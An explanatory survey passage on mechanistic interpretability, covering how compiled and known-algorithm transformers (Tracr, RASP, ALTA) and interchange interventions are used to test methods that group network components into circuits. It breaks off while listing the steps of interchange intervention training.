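# Testing circuit grouping and abstraction methods on transformers whose algorithm is known

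## What can a model with a known algorithm show about methods that group its parts?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what procedure the network follows. A network has too many parts for a person to follow individually, so many of their methods end by sorting the parts into a few groups and describing what each group does. When a network is trained on ordinary data, nobody knows the correct groups. Researchers can therefore test these methods on known-algorithm models, which they build or train to run a chosen procedure with each step in a known place, and check whether the groups are correct.

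### Components, circuits and groups

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. A component is one attention head or one MLP layer, treated as a single node of the computation.

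*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how components communicate, and much later work relies on this description. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have written. A component in layer 20 can therefore use what a component in layer 2 wrote, which makes the network of possible connections very dense. The stream also has no natural axes, because rotating it together with the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to hold a meaningful quantity.

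The circuit for a behaviour is the subset of a network's components, and of the connections between them, that produces it, usually a fraction of the whole network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. They gave the model sentences that break off just before a name. In one, Mary and John have gone to a store together and the text stops at "John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Twenty-six heads were mainly responsible for the prediction, and the researchers sorted them into seven classes. Heads in one class detect that a name has already occurred, heads in another steer attention away from the repeated name, and heads in a third copy the remaining name to the output. The other four classes include backup heads that take over only when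 the researchers disable the usual copying heads. The circuit's algorithm is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Going from 26 heads to that procedure is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces many low-level parts with fewer groups or high-level variables and the relations between them. A high-level variable is a quantity in the procedure, such as "the name that occurs twice", that one or more parts of the network may represent.

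Researchers have more need for coarse-graining when they work with units smaller than whole components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) split the work of the MLP layers into features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, and drew graphs of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. Even after pruning, such a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In one example, a small model was given the N of the acronym for a fictional National Digital Analytics Group and supplied "DAG". Three nodes in this example's graph respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three nodes feed the same later nodes. After enough merging, a person can see from the graph that the words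 Digital, Analytics and Group each contribute a first letter and that later nodes put the letters together.

### How a sensible grouping can be wrong

Merging the three "digital" nodes was a judgement, though an easy one. Ameisen and colleagues grouped nodes by different criteria depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They also tried clustering the nodes automatically, but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed.

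Researchers who automate the grouping must decide what to optimise. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has, but they propose that its members should behave alike, no group should dominate the others, and members should not push the output in opposite directions. These aims can conflict. The researchers tested their clustering on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With 64 groups, their chosen algorithm scored 0.19 for similarity within groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. A variant scored 0.27, but its groups were far more lopsided, and the two members had opposite effects on the output in 5.2% of within-group pairs, against 0.0% for the chosen algorithm. These scores don't show which grouping is closer to how Llama computes the answer.

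Without a known algorithm, researchers can compare a method's groups with those people make. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to group features based on their descriptions. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those of human annotators. On 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas case). This is a real check, but it covers only one variable, which everybody expected to find.

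Published human groupings are also less reliable as a reference than they look. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's analysis of six circuits with experts' published analyses. One attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, had been labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, but in a check on 150 text samples, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which could reproduce the published GPT-2 name circuit from memory, so some of its agreement with the experts may be recall.

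Haklay and colleagues then tried a score that needs no experts. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's behaviour, and a good grouping puts such heads together. On an acronym-completion task, the best machine-made grouping scored 0.30 and the experts' grouping scored 0.16. The machine-made grouping may be better, or the score may reward something other than shared function. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which is true using a naturally trained model.

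In an earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by building the network themselves. They were criticising probes, which are classifiers trained to read some quantity off a network's internal activity. In their small network, a probe successfully reads out information that has no influence on the output. They could be sure the probe's result was misleading because they had designed the network that way.

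### The known-answer test

The same approach works as a general test of interpretability methods. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, which nobody can establish on models whose true circuits are unknown. The test has four steps.

1. Fix an algorithm. To sort a list of distinct numbers, for instance, count for each number how many others are smaller, then move the number to the place that the count gives.
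2. Put the algorithm in a network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, do this with a compiler that computes the weights from a program, while Gupta and colleagues train networks to match a prescribed circuit. In the compiled sorting network, the first attention layer and the first MLP layer produce the count, the second attention layer moves the numbers, and the second MLP layer does nothing.
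3. Hide the answer from the method under test, which gets the weights, some inputs and the resulting internal activity.
4. Compare what the method returns with the algorithm and the places where its steps run.

How much the tester hides depends on what the method claims to do. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, distinguish methods that check a high-level model proposed by an expert from methods that have to discover one. The tester gives a checking method the algorithm and hides only where in the network its variables are, but hides both from a discovery method. Saulus and colleagues test their own discovery method partly on simulated systems whose correct high-level model is known.

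Comparing the answers in step 4 tests separately whether the method selected the right components, grouped them correctly, and identified the variable each group carries. For the sorting network, a correct selection leaves out the idle second MLP layer. A correct grouping puts the first attention layer and the first MLP layer together, because they jointly produce the count of smaller numbers, and keeps the second attention layer separate. A method could get the first group right but mislabel its variable as the size of each number. Within any one list, size and count rise together, so the wrong label would fit much of the activity.

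A good result on one of these questions is little evidence of a good result on the others. Haklay and colleagues separate the questions even when evaluating trained models. They score agreement about which components share a function separately from agreement about what the function is, and they take the selection of components as given.

### Swapping a value in from another input

Passively observing the model on a single list would never reveal that the label in the sorting example is wrong. To tell what a group of parts carries, researchers change its value and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input (the base) while setting some internal values to what they would be on another input (the source).

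Geiger and colleagues give an example using addition. An algorithm takes three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, computes $S = a + b$, and outputs $S + c$. A neural network also takes three digits and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that some location $L$ in the network holds $S$. An alignment is a mapping of this kind, from high-level variables to the parts or directions of the network that represent them.

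On the base input, (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes $S = 3$ and outputs 6. On the source input, (4, 5, 6), it computes $S = 9$. If we run the algorithm on the base with $S$ set to 9, it outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. To do the matching experiment on the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at $L$. We then run it on (1, 2, 3), replace the activity at $L$ with the recording, and let the later layers finish. If $L$ holds $a + b$, the network also outputs 12.

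A result of 12 would be weaker evidence than it seems, because of the digits in this example. Each source digit is exactly 3 larger than its base digit, so a location holding $b + c$ or $a + c$ gives 12 too. A source of (7, 5, 4) tells them apart:

| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 10 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 13 |
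| $a$ alone | 9 | 12 |
| the full total | 15 | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

So the test needs many pairs. Write $H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output on base $b$ when $S$ takes its value from source $s$, and $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output under the matching swap. The hypothesis about $L$ requires

$$H_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base and every source. Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs and hence a million ordered pairs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a similar one holds for a second location that carries $c$, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: interventions on the high-level model and the matching interventions on the network have matching effects. This demands less of the network's wiring than one might think. Every neuron may connect to every neuron in the next layer, and the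 activity at $L$ may even vary with $c$, provided that nothing later in the network uses that information.

$L$ can be a direction in the network's activity rather than a whole component or a single neuron. Suppose that one neuron holds $a + b + c$ and another holds $a + b - c$. Half their sum is $a + b$, which neither neuron holds alone. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines both the ordinary interchange intervention and a distributed one, which replaces the base's value along such a direction with the source's. On the base (1, 2, 3) the two neurons hold 6 and 0, and on the source (4, 5, 6) they hold 15 and 3. The swap changes half the sum from 3 to 9 and leaves half the difference at 3, so the neurons then hold 12 and 6. If the network takes its answer from the first neuron, it outputs 12, which matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. Swapping only the first neuron would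 have given 15.

Agreement on every pair is a strict standard, and researchers usually report how close a network comes to it. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a set $P$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[H_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

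where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, IIA is 0.93. The floor is above zero: a location that the network ignores still matches whenever base and source happen to have the same $a + b$, which is true of 6.7% of all pairs in the digit example. At the other end, a score of 1 shows that this algorithm fits under this alignment, and whether some other algorithm would fit equally well is a further question, one that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes up.

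A known algorithm helps most in interpreting low and middling scores. After addition, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, a Google language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 88% of a hard test set. They searched it for places that carry the intermediate results of a tree-shaped logical procedure and found only a partial match. BERT may follow the procedure loosely, or it may follow it closely in places the search did not reach, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In a model with a known algorithm, somebody deliberately put the procedure there, so if a method returns an alignment with a low IIA, the alignment is wrong.

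## How is a program compiled into transformer weights?

To compile a program into transformer weights, researchers write it in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language in which every operation has a counterpart in a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP as a model of how transformers compute. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns each RASP operation into matrices.

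### RASP

A RASP program works on sequences with one value per input token position. A sequence operation, or s-op, is a function that takes the input and returns such a sequence. Two s-ops are built in: `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counted from 0. On the input "hey", `tokens` gives [h, e, y] and `indices` gives [0, 1, 2].

Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using values from other positions. On "hey", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] and `tokens == "e"` gives [F, T, F]. In a transformer, an MLP layer performs these operations.

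Moving information between positions takes two operations. The first, `select`, compares every position with every position and returns a selector, a square table of trues and falses. Each row belongs to a position that receives information (the query), and each column to a position it might read from (the key). For `select(indices, indices, <)`, an entry is true where the key's index is smaller than the query's, so on "hey" the selector is

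$$\begin{bmatrix} F & F & F \\ T & F & F \\ T & T & F \end{bmatrix}.$$

The second operation, `aggregate`, averages the values of an s-op over the selected columns of each row. With this selector and the s-op `indices + 1`, the first row has no selected columns and gets the default value 0, the second gets 1, and the third gets the mean of 1 and 2. The result is [0, 1, 1.5]. A selector corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` corresponds to the averaging the head does with that pattern.

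Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the trues in each row. If each position selects every position that has the same token, the widths on "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], because the letter l occurs twice.

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, and whether one position selects another depends only on the values at those two positions. Weiss and colleagues could therefore determine a network's layout from a program. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a layer after everything it depends on, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP layer where its inputs are available. Reversing a sequence, for instance, takes one head to compute the length and a second, one layer later, to copy the token from the opposite end.

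The paper predicts only the layout and leaves the calculation of actual weights out of scope. To check the layouts, the researchers trained transformers of the predicted sizes on the tasks. Average accuracy at reversing was 99.9% with the predicted two layers and 23.1% with one. For sorting, removing a layer lowered accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.0%. The one-layer networks had apparently found another method, which counts how often each token of the small alphabet occurs and builds the sorted list from the counts. A network that has learned to sort may therefore not be running the sorting program its trainers intended, so a tester who needs to be certain which program it runs has to compile that program into the weights.

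### Tracr's six steps

Tracr accepts a slightly restricted version of RASP. The programmer marks each s-op as categorical or numerical. The network stores a categorical value as a one-hot code, with one dimension for each possible value and a 1 in the current value's dimension. It stores a numerical value as a number in a single dimension. Every input starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The compiler works in six steps.

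1. It traces the program and draws a graph of it. `tokens` and `indices` are the starting nodes, each operation is a further node, and the output is the end.
2. It lists the values that each node can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are, though it sometimes includes values that never occur.
3. It translates each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, which works as a lookup table for categorical values and as a piecewise linear approximation for numerical ones. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention block. The selector determines the matrix $W_{QK}$, which controls where the head attends, and the `aggregate` determines $W_{OV}$, which controls what the head copies and where it writes the result. At this stage Tracr also merges consecutive elementwise operations into one.
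4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and a block has to come after the blocks it depends on. Tracr uses the longest path from the input to each node, plus some heuristics for putting parallel blocks in the same layer. The result is always correct but sometimes deeper than it needs to be.
5. It lays out the residual stream. Every s-op gets its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and keeps it through the whole network even if only one layer uses it.
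6. It writes out the weight matrices. Parallel MLP blocks become one MLP layer, parallel heads go side by side in one attention layer, and the two matrices of each head split into the four that standard transformer code expects.

Before step 6, the model is written in an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. In Craft, the dimensions of a vector space have labels, such as `tokens:a` for "the token here is a", and a matrix specifies which labelled directions a block reads from and writes to. Someone testing an interpretability method can use the same labels to look up what each dimension of the finished network represents.

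The attention blocks need some care, because a RASP selector can have a row with no trues in it and an attention head can't attend to nothing. A head scores every position and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Tracr first builds a matrix $\tilde{W}_{QK}$ that scores selected positions 1 and the rest 0. It then adds a score $\beta$ for BOS and multiplies everything by a large number $1/T$, by default 100:

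$$W_{QK} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tilde{W}_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right).$$

Here $x_{\text{bos}}$ is the direction that marks the BOS token and $x_{\text{one}}$ is a direction in which every position holds a 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, selected positions score 100, BOS scores 50 and the others score 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a selected position outweighs BOS by a factor of $e^{50}$, and $k$ selected positions get a weight of almost exactly $1/k$ each. If the row selects nothing, BOS outweighs each other position by the same factor and gets almost all the attention. With $\beta = 1$, BOS ties with the selected positions and always gets some of the attention, which is useful for counting.

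### A program with one component per variable

Lindner and colleagues' main example, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", including the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of one-hot codes for the token and its position, along with the constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs` as plain numbers.

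There are four layers, two of which do nothing. The architecture has to start with an attention layer, but the program has nothing to move between positions yet, so attention layer 1 is idle. MLP layer 1 reads the token code and writes `is_x`. In attention layer 2, a single head averages `is_x` over all positions up to the current one and writes `frac_prevs`. MLP layer 2 is idle again, and the output is read-off from the `frac_prevs` dimension. On the input "xacx" the values are:

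| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from MLP layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention weight on each position so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, from attention layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An interchange intervention confirms the label on MLP layer 1. The base input is "xacx" and the source input is "cxxa", for which `is_x` is [0, 1, 1, 0]. When these values replace the base's `is_x` values, the head averages them and the network outputs [0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2], as the program does under the same substitution. Nothing after MLP layer 1 reads the token code directly, so the base's letters can affect the output only through that layer.

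This is about the easiest grouping problem there could be. Each variable has one component and each working component has one variable.

### A variable that takes two components

The sorting network from the previous section comes from a program called `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. On the list 4, 2, 7 it runs as follows.

| Line of the program | Result |
|---|---|
| `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` | Each number selects the numbers smaller than itself |
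| `target_pos = selector_width(smaller)` | [1, 0, 2] |
| `sel_sort = select(target_pos, indices, ==)` | Position 0 selects the 2, position 1 the 4, position 2 the 7 |
| `sort = aggregate(sel_sort, tokens)` | [2, 4, 7] |

(Lindner and colleagues print the first line with ≤, which would count each number itself as well. Their description is of a count of smaller numbers, and that is what positions starting from 0 require.)

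The second line is difficult for a transformer because attention computes averages, and `target_pos` is a count. Tracr gets round this with the BOS token. The head in attention layer 1 attends equally to the $w$ smaller numbers and to BOS, and it copies a 1 from BOS and a 0 from everything else. Its output is therefore

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + w}.$$

For 4, 2 and 7 this gives 1/2, 1 and 1/3. MLP layer 1 then computes $w = 1/x - 1$, which recovers the counts 1, 0 and 2. It writes each count as a one-hot code because Tracr's attention layers can only match categorical values. Attention layer 2 uses these codes to move each number to its place.

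Attention layer 1 and MLP layer 1 belong together because neither produces `target_pos` alone. But the residual stream between them holds the quantity $1/(1+w)$, and a method that reported it as a separate variable would be describing the network accurately. The program has one variable here because Tracr treats `selector_width` as a single operation. Weiss and colleagues define the same operation in terms of `select` and `aggregate`, and a program written that way has more nodes. The correct grouping therefore depends on which operations the compiler's language treats as basic, and anyone scoring a method on such a network has to decide whether a finer grouping is an error.

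### What the compiler decides about groups

Conversely, one component can carry several variables. The program `pair_balance` takes the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets and subtracts the fraction that are closing brackets. It calls `frac_prevs` twice, yet the compiled network has no more layers than the network for a single call. MLP layer 1 computes both indicator variables, attention layer 2 computes both fractions, and MLP layer 2, which is idle in the single-call network, does the subtraction. A method that treats each MLP layer as a single node can't separate the two indicators, because they are separate only as directions in the residual stream. The two fractions come from different heads, so a method that works with heads may be able to separate them, though Weiss and colleagues point out that a compiler could also merge aggregations into one head if they share a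 selector and a layer.

Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so the intermediate results of a chain of them never appear in the residual stream. For example, a variant of the sorting program that handles duplicates starts by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number, to break ties. This takes a couple of additions and a division in the program, but Tracr compiles them into one MLP layer. The reference answer for a test should therefore come from the compiler's graph after merging, so that a method isn't marked wrong for failing to find the partial sums.

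*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's way of assigning layers often produces more layers than the program needs. The extra layers are idle and belong to no variable. The layer in which a variable appears also depends partly on how Tracr assigns layers, not only on the program.

Researchers still use the compiler's labels as ground truth, sometimes on very small problems. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) tests a geometric score on Tracr models, using all 30 sequences of one to four letters over the alphabet {a, b}. The score should distinguish the pair of directions that the compiler assigned to a component's feature from other pairs. But at the components that write the final output, all 500 randomly drawn pairs tied with the compiler's pair, even though the compiler's labels were correct.

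### What Tracr leaves out

Tracr's networks have no layer normalisation, which in trained transformers normally rescales the residual vector before a component reads it. Leaving it out makes compilation much simpler, because a 1 written in the `is_x` dimension is still a 1 when a later layer reads it. With normalisation, the value the later layer reads would depend on everything else in the residual vector at that position.

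Tracr also rejects most of the boolean combinations of selectors that RASP allows, such as "select positions that satisfy A or B", because of how attention turns scores into weights. Suppose we add the score matrices of two selectors, so that a position scores 2 if both select it, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. To implement "and", we can give BOS a score of 3/2, so that only positions scoring 2 beat it, and then multiply all the scores by 100. For "or", positions scoring 1 and 2 should get equal weight, but the multiplication that suppresses the zeros also gives a 2 $e^{100}$ times the weight of a 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selectors read separate variables, no other matrix works either, except for selectors of a very restricted kind.

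A programmer can get around the restriction by using an MLP layer to combine two variables into one that has a value for each pair of their values. This adds a variable that the original program did not have, with 100 values if the two original variables have 10 each. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this, partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors and heads.

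The omission that matters most for grouping is probably superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Step 5 rules this out by giving each variable a separate subspace. Separate subspaces require a wide network. For C-RASP, a later dialect of the language, *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a width of two dimensions per program variable plus a constant, and adds that nearly orthogonal directions might need less. Tracr's variables also lie along single coordinates of the residual stream, so a method could succeed just by inspecting coordinates one at a time. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the stream to hide the coordinates, or compressing it, which the next section covers.

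Finally, a RASP program maps each input to one definite output, so it can't raise or lower the probability of certain words, as many circuits in language models do.

### Collections of programs

A method that works on `frac_prevs` and `sort_unique` could still fail on other programs, so testers need many programs, and RASP is slow to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. Most have 3 to 10 RASP functions, the longest has 43, and the largest networks have 2.7 million parameters. They had hoped language models could write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, the best model at the time, wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly when given 20 examples and five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. People wrote the remaining RASP programs.

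Each program had to run, match an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile. The compiled transformer then had to match the function on the same 1,000 inputs. This last check is needed because some correct RASP programs compile into weights that are not equivalent to the program.

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because Tracr's weights are much sparser than trained ones and a method could come to depend on that sparsity. They add that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. However, Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on a property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack, so a good method could fail this easier test.

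Other researchers randomly generate many RASP programs to train networks that recover programs from transformer weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer find that these random programs are often hard to decipher and unlike realistic algorithms.

### ALTA: loops and sparse rules

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind and Google built ALTA, the compiler closest in purpose to Tracr. ALTA differs from Tracr in two main ways.

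The first is that ALTA programs can loop. All layers of the compiled network have the same weights, so each layer runs the loop once. One ALTA program determines whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity and a flag that shows whether that parity is final. At the start, only the first position is final. In every layer, two attention heads read the parity and the flag of the left neighbour. If the neighbour is final and the current position is not, the MLP combines the two parities and sets the flag. On [1, 0, 1], the second position becomes final in the first layer, with parity 1, and the third in the second layer, with parity 0. The result is [1, 1, 0], and the last value is the parity of the whole sequence.

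In a network like this, the same two heads and MLP take part in every step. Grouping the components would reveal little about the algorithm, because the steps differ in when they happen and at which position. ALTA's MLP can be divided more finely, because each hidden unit in its rule-matching layer represents one rule of the program.

The second difference is that an ALTA rule includes only the variables it depends on, whereas Tracr's MLPs need an entry for every combination of input values. Recognising 1,000 five-letter words takes 1,000 rules, but a full lookup table would need $26^5$ entries, nearly 12 million. This makes much larger programs possible. Shaw and colleagues compiled a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" have to be translated into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the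 compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. However, the program needs many layers, up to 512 for the longest commands.

ALTA's selectors are more restricted than RASP's. They can only test whether two values are equal or whether one belongs to a set, but an MLP layer can prepare the values beforehand, so little is lost. Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalisation, and it has only limited support for numerical computation. Shaw and colleagues mention test cases for interpretability tools as a possible use, but their own experiments study what transformers can learn. Much as Weiss and colleagues saw with sorting, transformers trained on the parity task behaved like a program that counts all the ones in a single layer, not like the step-by-step program above. They failed on inputs with more ones than they had seen in training.

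Another language, PSL, is modeled on production systems from cognitive science. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles PSL programs into attention-only transformers that generate output token by token. Weiss and colleagues, by contrast, designed RASP for transformers that process the whole input at once.

### Compilers of 2025 and 2026

Newer compilers mostly aim instead to make networks compute exactly. Some compile a general-purpose computer rather than a particular program. *Loom* (2026) describes a transformer whose weights stay the same whatever program it runs, because the program is stored in the data that passes through the network. It also describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language, in a transformer with seven layers and a width of 36. The weights of such a network are fully known, but the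 network is a poor test for grouping methods. If it ran a sorting program, no component would belong to `target_pos`, because the same components would serve every variable of every program.

Other compilers write programs into existing language models, so they have to handle the parts of a modern transformer that Tracr leaves out. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that current models violate Tracr's assumptions because they have normalisation, their MLPs lack bias terms, and they encode relative positions. Normalisation is the hardest of these to handle, because it multiplies everything in the residual stream by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens. Sah stores a fixed reference value next to each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so the compiled circuit uses their ratio, which stays the same.

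Sah used this method to add circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The method adds separate dimensions for the circuits, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. Sah reports accuracies of 99.17% and 100% on 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers. These are Sah's own measurements, from a single-author preprint.

*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes four related projects that also use Qwen models: two compile a processor into Qwen 3.5 4B, a third compiles a parallel processor into a smaller Qwen model, and a fourth compiles a file system. *LM2* compiles a small trained network into a larger model. The small network's location is then known exactly, but its algorithm is unknown, as with any other trained network. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce,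 layer by layer, the internal representations of a Tracr model. This keeps the known algorithm but gives up exact placement.

A compiled circuit inside a real language model is attractive for testing interpretability methods because a method has to find it among billions of weights that do other things. Sah's circuits would be too easy to find, though, because they sit in dimensions that the original model never used and have no connections to its own weights. A method could find them by looking for the part of the network that is disconnected from the rest.

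## How can a model be made more like a trained one while its algorithm stays known?

Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. Gupta and colleagues object that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that it uses only a small part of its activity for the task. Researchers have tried to fix this by compressing a compiled model or by training a new network to follow the compiled model's algorithm. Both methods make the network more realistic, but the tester then knows less about how it stores its variables.

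### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried compression in the paper that introduced Tracr. A compiled model's residual stream has $D$ dimensions, enough to keep every variable separate. They added a $D \times d$ matrix $W$, with $d < D$. Components write their results through $W$ into a stream of only $d$ dimensions, and read from it through the transpose $W^\top$, which maps the contents back to $D$ dimensions. Every layer uses the same $W$, which gradient descent trains while the compiled weights stay fixed.

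Each row of $W$ is the direction in the narrow stream that stands for one dimension of the wide stream. If $x_j$ is the value in dimension $j$ and $w_j$ is the matching row, a component that looks up dimension $i$ receives

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j.$$

If all the rows had length 1 and were perpendicular, this would be exactly $x_i$. But a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular directions, so $W$ has to either shrink some rows towards zero, which discards those dimensions of $x$, or let some directions overlap. If the rows for $i$ and $k$ have a dot product of 0.3, a component that reads $x_i$ also picks up 0.3 times $x_k$. This does little harm if the two values are rarely nonzero at the same time.

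Lindner and colleagues trained $W$ to minimise the average of two losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$, over the inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The output loss keeps the compressed model's answers correct, and the layer loss is meant to preserve the algorithm by training each of its layers to match the output of the corresponding compiled layer.

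This method compressed the residual stream of `frac_prevs`, the program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. Performance got worse only below 6. In an 8-dimensional version that Lindner and colleagues examined, the code for the token x and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` had mostly kept their own directions. The codes for the tokens a, b and c had disappeared, since the program only uses whether a token is x. The codes for positions overlapped, which does little harm because each token has only one position. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, did not select the needed variables in this way.

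The direction for `is_x` also partly overlapped with the direction for the token x, presumably because the two carry nearly the same information. Earlier studies of superposition used very small networks on simple tasks, so they could not show how a network stores a variable alongside another variable computed from it.

This compressed model is better for testing because a method can no longer find the variables by inspecting coordinates one at a time, but the rows of $W$ still give the direction of each variable.

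### A correct answer with a different encoding

Compression worked less well for the sorting program `sort_unique`. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs didn't closely match those of the original model. Lindner and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the average stayed at about 0.8.

They traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable that holds the position where each number should go. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot code, such as [0, 1, 0] for position 1. The compressed model uses a single dimension, which suggests it stores the position as a plain number.

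Tracr's attention blocks can't match plain numbers, but attention in general can. If a number has to go to position $p$, a head can score each position $j$ as $2pj - j^2$, which is highest where $j = p$. For $p = 1$, positions 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1 and 0. So the compressed network can use another encoding and still carry out the same steps in the same order.

How much this weakens the ground truth depends on the method under test. The compiler's answer is still valid for testing a method that only identifies which layers produce `target_pos`, but not for testing one that looks for directions. The compiler's labels include a separate direction for "goes to position 1", which the compressed network seems to lack, so a method that correctly reported a single numerical direction would be wrong according to the labels.

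Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth, but also an opportunity to learn which encodings networks prefer. The new encoding appeared even in a fairly restrictive setup, where only $W$ could change and the layer loss directly penalised that encoding. Other weightings of the two losses gave similar results. Using a different matrix at each layer or training more of the weights might have made the model more realistic but enforced the original computation less strictly.

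Compression also leaves the model's structure alone. As Gupta and colleagues point out, components that were entirely zero before compression are still there afterwards.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

The other remedy is to train the weights from scratch while controlling what the components compute. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* with interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses the interchange intervention as a training objective instead of a test.

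1. Choose an alignment $\Pi$, so that $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network that should carry the high-level variable $V$.
2. Draw a base and a source input, and carry out matching interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network.
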